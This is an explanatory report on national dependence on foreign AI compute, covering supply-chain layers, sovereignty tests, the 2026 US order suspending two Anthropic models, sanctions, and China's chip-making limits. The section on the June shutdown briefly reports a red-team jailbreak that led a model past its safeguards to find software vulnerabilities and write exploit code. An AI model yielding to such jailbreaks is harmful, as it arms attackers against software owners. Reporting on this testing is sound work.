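# Sovereign Compute and AI Self-Sufficiency versus Diversified Dependence among Nations

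## What does a nation depend on when it uses AI, and what can it do about it?

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It is sovereign when a state can direct it under its own law and keep it running without a foreign party's consent. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the United States controls 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

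Governments can respond to this dependence in two broad ways. Self-sufficiency, or autarky, means producing everything AI requires domestically, at every layer. Diversified dependence means buying from several foreign suppliers, chosen so that no single one can stop supply. Hardly any country follows either approach in its pure form. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, gives the usual reason for concern: states may want AI for military analysis, power grids and emergency response, and few would trust an adversary's technology with those jobs.

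### One request, traced back to the mine

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI needs, from minerals up to applications. An official in a middle power, an economically important country that cannot match the United States or China in AI, might ask an assistant to summarise a court ruling.

The application on the official's screen is the easiest layer to replace, since a local firm can usually write another. It passes the text to a model, for which the ministry has fewer suppliers to choose from. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, it will probably buy from an American firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, described in the next section, affected this layer. The ministry could instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and no supplier could recall the copy on its own disks. But Chinese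 developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models, by CSET's count, so the ministry would look to China for later versions.

Inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, usually happens on a rented cloud. Synergy Research Group estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon held 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Those figures cover all cloud services, but ownership of AI hardware is similarly concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

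The servers a country relies on may well be abroad. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres. Only 132 had accelerators, the chips that do AI's arithmetic. These were spread across 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training models. A middle power can more easily secure its own electricity, though that can run short. Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that data centres took 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The Irish regulator now requires new ones to provide matching generation or storage.

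Epoch AI tracks the flagship accelerators of six companies, four American (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and two Chinese (Huawei and Cambricon). Companies elsewhere, such as France's VSORA, also design accelerators, but a government that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese chips could not yet equip a large data centre with theirs.

Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK hynix took 50% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein reported in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Buyers therefore have competing suppliers, but SK hynix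 and Samsung are both South Korean, and their production is concentrated enough that Bernstein could base its estimate on exports from a few Korean provinces.

Packaging joins the memory and the processor into one unit. The custom chips that cloud companies order as an alternative to Nvidia's also need processors, memory and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes one from the American designer Broadcom with four 2-nanometre processor dies, one die for input and output, and six memory modules. TSMC of Taiwan does much of this advanced packaging itself, though there are a few alternatives, such as Amkor, ASE and Intel.

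TSMC also makes most of the processors. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives its share of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other firms' designs, in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover all kinds of chips, and they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes TSMC's full order book at its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines to both Nvidia-style processors and custom AI chips. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in the same quarter, but the growth came from PC components, supporting chips for AI servers and memory. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google will, in all likelihood, still depend on TSMC to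 make the chips.

Factories that make advanced chips depend on ASML of the Netherlands, the only firm that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on those chips. ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Further up the supply chain, China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium.

Government plans tend to miss these lower layers. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, and check 117 policy documents for mentions of each element. Four elements account for a third of all mentions: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned.

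### Three tests of sovereign compute

A ministry told that its AI is sovereign may still not know which part of this chain the word covers. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, whose abstract circulates in Chinese under the title *人工智能计算主权*, distinguish three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms whose accelerators the data centres use. These levels make usable tests with one change, which is to look at who operates the machines, because the owner and operator can differ.

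Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus of several gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, easily passes the test of location but fails on operator and chips. It is on Emirati soil, with Emirati money and energy behind it, but Tanner and colleagues report that American firms supply the chips and models and run the systems. An earlier deal between Microsoft and G42, the state-aligned Emirati AI group, is similar. G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control and carries the compliance duties under an agreement between governments. If sites were classified by owner, this one would be Emirati, although Microsoft decides much of what happens inside it.

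The operator's nationality matters because a state may claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over whatever happens on its territory. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call such a company a jurisdictional hook. American authorities can already use this hook under the CLOUD Act of 2018 to compel an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee that data in France would be protected from such demands (*Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter ciphertalk).

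Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and for 56% among projects with a stated AI use. Domestic firms operated 11% by value. These estimates are rough because data collection ended in 2024 and investment is used as a proxy for computing power. The team also found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share could be much higher. But China's projects are under-recorded, which would make the American share look too high.

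The chip test is the hardest to pass, and it has two parts because the designer and the factory may be under different governments. An Nvidia processor made at a TSMC plant in Taiwan is subject to American export controls (rules that require a licence before a good, technology or service goes to foreigners), and events in the Taiwan Strait could also disrupt its supply. Passing a test does not prove that a government has control. Liu and Turobov link Swiss-based companies to nine positions in the supply chain and Swiss territory to only one, while they link Vietnamese firms to one and Vietnamese territory to four. They warn that neither kind of link alone gives the government control of the activity.

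### The range of options

Full self-sufficiency would mean passing all three tests and controlling every layer beneath them. China comes closest, with its own models, clouds and accelerators. Tanner and colleagues judge this structurally infeasible for almost any country. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, which all gain from open markets, but the dependence on single suppliers at the bottom of the stack supports the same conclusion.

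More commonly, countries seek control of only some layers of AI. India builds language models and public computing facilities while relying on American clouds and on accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. France backs Mistral, which partners with Nvidia. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, with stricter terms for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press. Countries need to choose layers carefully because the layers depend on one another. In the planning model in *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), control over models rises with the product of a country's data and computing capacity, so a large data centre adds little control if the country has hardly any data of its own to train on.

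A country can instead keep several foreign suppliers. Singapore, for example, has both the American Google Cloud and the Chinese Alibaba Cloud. Richardson and colleagues found a mix of American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

Fallbacks are systems or stocks, usually less capable, that keep essential services running when the main supply stops. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a government without a fallback cannot enforce its own rules against the company that runs its AI, so it recommends a small, pooled reserve of compute.

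Aligning with one power, as the United Arab Emirates has done in its American projects, gives a nation quick access to the best hardware, but that power can change the terms.

Commercial products blur these categories. Nvidia sells "AI factories" in more than 25 countries, and the large American cloud providers offer versions of their services that run disconnected from their main networks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist James Landay about a survey of such products, concludes that these products rearrange dependence on American firms without ending it. Tanner and colleagues recommend what they call managed interdependence, in which a country keeps foreign suppliers but limits the danger through alliances, domestic capacity at chosen layers, and standards that let it move its systems between providers.

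### How fast it hurts, and how hard it is to replace

Which layers a country should fund depends on the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability, which the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before it adjusts its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. In their oil example, two countries that import the same share of their petroleum are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is far more vulnerable.

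The layers of the AI stack differ in how quickly a cutoff causes harm (sensitivity) and how hard the supplier is to replace (vulnerability). Models combine high sensitivity with low vulnerability. If a provider ends service, a ministry's assistant stops within seconds, but a prepared ministry could have another model answering within days. Accelerators combine low sensitivity with high vulnerability. If deliveries stopped, installed chips would keep working for years, but no amount of money could quickly replace TSMC's factories. Clouds fall in between and are easy to misjudge, because rival providers exist but switching is slow and expensive. Landay compares it to changing cable companies, with a country's whole AI infrastructure at stake. A government that considers only sensitivity will protect the layer that fails first and may neglect the one it cannot replace.

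A nation's dependence gives power to the states it depends on. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 paper of that name. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known case is SWIFT, the bank-messaging system that cut off Iranian banks in 2012. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* extends the argument to Nvidia and compute. The CLOUD Act gives Washington something like the panopticon effect, and export controls work at the chokepoints, a few of which, like ASML's machines, belong to smaller states.

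Such power may weaken with use, since a customer who has lost supply once will look elsewhere. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the same applies to middle powers that hope to deter a cut-off with their own minerals, cheap energy or large markets. They may be able to make such a threat only once before the providers diversify away from them.

### Four risks that pull against each other

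A cut-off happens when a foreign government or firm deliberately ends supply. A shared disruption happens when an event, such as a war, a disaster or an accident at one chokepoint, stops several suppliers at once. War is also a separate risk, because chip policies may change what each side would lose by fighting. The last risk is an AI race that escapes oversight, in which states and companies build more capable systems faster than anyone can test or supervise them because each fears falling behind.

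It would be convenient to treat all four as a single "exposure", and Singh and Sengupta do something close to that. Their planner picks a level of openness O between 0 (autarky) and 1 (full participation in international networks). Openness yields benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which grow ever more slowly, and costs pO, which rise in a straight line. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity to risk λ, the best level is where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

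O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With the illustrative values g = 1, k = 4, p = 1 and α = 0.5, a government with λ = 1 should choose an openness of 0.25, and one that worries half as much should choose 0.75. The formula shows why cautious and confident governments can reasonably differ. But p is a single number, so the model doesn't distinguish five suppliers that share a factory from five that don't, and a cut-off does the same harm as an earthquake.

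A country that buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google is protected if any one company refuses to sell, but not if Washington restricts all three or an earthquake in Taiwan disrupts production. Adding Huawei guards against American restrictions but exposes the country to Chinese ones. A domestic chip plant lowers the risk of a foreign cut-off, though it will still need ASML's machines. If that plant becomes the only source, a single fire or power failure can halt the supply of new chips.

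Self-sufficiency also affects the other two risks. Countries that no longer need Taiwan's factories would lose less in a war over the island, but they might have one less reason to prevent it. A national laboratory that builds its own frontier model makes its country harder to cut off, but it adds another competitor to the race.

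## Has anyone actually been cut off from AI?

Yes, though access to frontier models has been cut off only briefly. On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Washington lifted the order 18 days later. Before that, sanctions had cut some organisations off from their e-mail and cloud services, and a dispute over a Dutch chipmaker had left carmakers short of parts. In March 2026 drones damaged data centres in the Gulf.

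### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected cyber-defence organisations could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

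The two sides disagree about what happened next. An American official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested this and found that several weaker models could, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter in its support.

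Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

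The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so the only sure way to comply was to turn both models off for everyone. A company that sold only to verified organisations might have been able to separate its users, but Anthropic could not do so at short notice with a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

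*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the suspended models into their daily operations stopped in the middle of tasks. The loss also weakened some allied countries' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, so a customer who had prepared could have switched to a somewhat weaker model the same evening. This fits the pattern that models are the layer that fails fastest and is easiest to replace. Even for a prepared customer, the switch might have taken longer, because companies may first need to check their data-handling rules and their promises to customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises.

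Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government on 30 June over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so the organisations abroad that used it for cyber defence were among the last to get an answer.

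Fable 5 came back slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users did not choose that change, and customers outside the United States had no part in the talks that led to it.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and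 Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's country.

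The weak point in the government's case is whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the model's parameters never leave the company's servers. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown also notes that the military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, while the order covered the whole world. Rozenshtein finds a narrower version of the government's case plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. But that would justify controls only on such outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government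 would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal, so a future administration could send the same kind of letter with that question still open. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Two Democrats and two Republicans had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), including what evidence and criteria he had used, whether he had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 act, and who would decide when to restore access.

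### How other countries reacted

President Emmanuel Macron of France publicly objected that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that might vanish overnight, Woodward and Rogoyski report. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, described Europeans as angry and pointed out that there had been no warning or transition period.

The day after the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as available without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model a day later, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana offered one that it promoted as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three as responses to the ban, which is probably right about the advertising. But training a model takes longer than a day or two, so Z.ai and Rio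 must have had theirs nearly ready before 12 June, and the releases are poor evidence that the ban caused anyone to build an alternative.

A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes the common European view that Washington had shown it could turn off Europe's AI. The models were just as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan, and the restriction most likely applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. On this view, the government was trying to deal with a safety problem and used the wrong tool.

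The evidence on motive is mixed. Reuters notes that the administration had put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Tech Policy Press cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. These possible motives concern Anthropic, China or hacking, not any allied government. The June order was still a deliberate cut-off, because a government chose to end supply to foreigners, but its effect on allied users was incidental.

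### Sanctions, car chips and drones

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Even if that is right, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of a decision in Washington. The court later moved towards open-source office software from a German supplier.

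In the second case, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's e-mail and other services in India, where the European sanctions had no legal force. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. A customer is thus exposed to the laws of any large market its supplier wants to stay in, as well as those of its own country and the supplier's home country. Both cut-offs were deliberate, but they were aimed at named targets and did not involve AI models. They matter here because Microsoft also sells AI through its cloud, often to the same customers under the same contracts.

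The Nexperia dispute shows how a quarrel between governments can stop supply to companies that have no part in it. Nexperia is a Dutch firm that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and electronics. It is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American export blacklist. In late September 2025, BIS published a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones, which would have covered Nexperia. The Dutch government feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe, so it used a Cold War emergency law to take control of the firm's major decisions. China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America.

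China eased its export ban in November, after a truce with the United States that also suspended the American rule. The Dutch government suspended its order too. China's ban was a deliberate cut-off, although the carmakers it hurt were not its target. The chips were not advanced, and several other firms make similar ones. But they were hard to replace because a carmaker must test each new part before using it, and because so much of one supplier's packaging took place in a single country. Buyers of AI hardware face a worse version of this problem because they have fewer alternatives for packaging.

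Physical attacks have also stopped computing services. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from fire-fighting. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that the others can carry on if one fails, but the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

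This was a shared disruption, because the supplier wanted to keep serving its customers and could not. It affected every tenant in those buildings, whatever their relations with Washington. A locally owned data centre on the same site would have burned just as easily. A copy of their systems in another region protected customers, but a law requiring data to stay in the country can rule that out.

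### How much fear is justified?

The cases give little support to the fear that Washington will cut off an ally's AI to punish it. The June order lasted less than three weeks and left every other American model available. Both Anthropic and the administration had strong reasons to end it. Anthropic was losing business and had filed confidentially to go public, and the administration, as Rozenshtein points out, risked shaking confidence in the whole American AI industry.

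But these reasons for restraint only shortened the order and did not prevent it. The government acted without published criteria, with almost no notice and with no exemption for allies, and its first exemptions went to American organisations. The company that received the letter learned few details of the alleged danger, so its foreign customers could not judge whether their own supplier might be next.

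The fear of losing service as a bystander is better supported, and it calls for different precautions. A government that expects to be targeted can try to deter a cutoff by threatening to withhold something in return. Such threats would not have helped the users of Fable 5, because Lutnick was not trying to get anything out of them. They needed a second model that they had already tested.

The length of the June shutdown may also be a poor guide to the next one. The dispute concerned a single jailbreak, which Anthropic could fix with a filter. If officials objected to a model's capabilities rather than a gap in its safeguards, there might be no quick fix. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 to find intrusions in a power grid would have been exposed for all 18 days, though one that used it to summarise documents lost little.

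Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou, while Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison supports their view that assurances between allies are never fully credible. It is a weaker guide to what a country can afford to do about AI, because a satellite system remains useful for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months.

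### Have the rules become more predictable?

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to American AI. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced an almost complete ban. All other countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal, faced caps on imported compute. For most of them, the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators from 2025 to 2027, though buyers that met security conditions could import more.

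The framework also placed model weights, the parameters of a trained model, under export control for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, but not open-weight models. It would not have stopped the public from using a model over the internet, since the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. On 13 May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace it. The administration stopped enforcing the rule, but it stayed on the books for another 18 months, although accounts often date the repeal to 13 May. Pillsbury, a law firm, says companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Many governments had disliked their place in the framework, but at least they knew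 what it was. The framework was therefore predictable on paper, but it was never tested in practice.

BIS formally removed most of the framework in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions. An American cloud provider that meets them can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. The rule therefore burdens the kind of locally owned compute that sovereignty programmes are meant to create.

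A second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly equal to 760 H100s. This avoids the legal weakness of the June order because it controls the chips rather than remote access to them. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule will make it harder for countries to spread their risk by hosting both American and Chinese cloud companies.

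The rule gives chip buyers more clarity than they had in the previous year and a half, since its thresholds are public and the government is taking comments for 60 days. Its origin is less reassuring. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS has also suspended the rule that would have covered Nexperia, first for a year and then, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), for two more months, until 10 January 2027.

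Access to models has become more orderly but not much more certain. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show new models to the government for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of customers whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Early review makes Washington less likely to recall a model after foreign customers have come to depend on it. But those customers may get new models later than American ones, or not at all, and a delay attracts less attention than a shutdown.

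The settlement with Anthropic also produced no general standard. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if the company breaks its commitments. Neither side has published the exact terms of those commitments. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion in its lawsuit, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no notice, hearing or appeal. The November rule then deleted the classification for model weights, and with it the 10²⁶ threshold, which was the only published test for when the United States would control an AI model. The power Lutnick used in June remains in force.

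## How close can a country come to making its own AI chips?

China has gone furthest in trying to make accelerators without foreign help, but it is still far from succeeding. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output has less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's chips also contain foreign memory. The United States, Japan and the European Union are subsidising new chip factories, but each programme covers only some of the production steps.

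### Why chips are the hardest layer

A factory makes a chip by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, layer after layer. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, into the same area. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. China's SMIC uses the previous generation of machines, which work with 193-nanometre light. It partly compensates by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, but each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own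 extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030 and expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until then.

Yield is the share of working chips on a wafer. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one than a small die. If A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area, a simple model gives the yield as

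Y = e^(−AD)

Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these processors work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Dies of that size are close to the largest that lithography machines can print.

Suppose two factories each process 1,000 wafers, at $10,000 per wafer, for accelerators that each contain two processor dies. One factory has 0.26 defects per square centimetre and the other has 0.10.

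| Die size | Defects per cm² | Yield | Accelerators from 1,000 wafers | Silicon cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 0.10 | 67% | 48,000 | $210 |
| 400 mm² | 0.26 | 35% | 25,000 | $400 |
| 800 mm² | 0.10 | 45% | 14,000 | $700 |
| 800 mm² | 0.26 | 12% | 4,000 | $2,500 |

With small dies, the worse factory makes about half as many accelerators as the better one from the same wafers, and each costs nearly twice as much in silicon. With large dies, it makes little more than a quarter as many. This probably explains why Huawei switched from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, even though smaller dies hold less computing power. Real factories do somewhat better than the formula predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

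Yield alone does not explain Huawei's low output. At the worse defect rate, 1.5 million accelerators with two 400-square-millimetre dies would take about 59,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, so Huawei would need only about one month's output, or two months' if the true yield were half as high.

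Memory is the tighter limit. To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer stacks about a dozen memory dies and joins them with thousands of tiny vertical connections. Small failure rates compound across the layers. If each of twelve layers succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work, but at 95% only 54% do. China's memory makers CXMT and YMTC had a record year in 2026, yet no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei uses memory of its own design in the Ascend 950 but has not named the manufacturer. It also plans to present a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026). Even with a good design, Huawei would still need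 a factory that can make the stacks reliably.

Packaging is easier for China. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades, and American export rules leave many of the necessary machines uncontrolled. But a packaging mistake destroys parts that already work. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages succeed, in which case Huawei needs a quarter more memory to make the same number of accelerators than if every package worked.

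Software determines how much of the hardware's power customers can use. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per second when the testers changed the program that managed it. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, has had years of corrections from the leading AI companies, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

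### Beijing's money and Washington's rules

China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and has since added two more rounds. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chinese officials have also reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half of the machines for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes pressure to meet up to 80% of demand from domestic sources.

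From the start, the American controls tried to hold China back at several points at once. In August 2022 Washington limited sales of the design software for the most advanced transistors, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). That October it restricted advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and barred Americans from supporting some kinds of chip production in Chinese factories. Washington also denied China the components it would need to build such machines itself, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that fell outside the limits. An October 2023 rule covered those chips too, so Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory as well.

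US policy on finished chips then changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the January rule that followed, which also covers AMD's MI325X. Officials now review each application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it.

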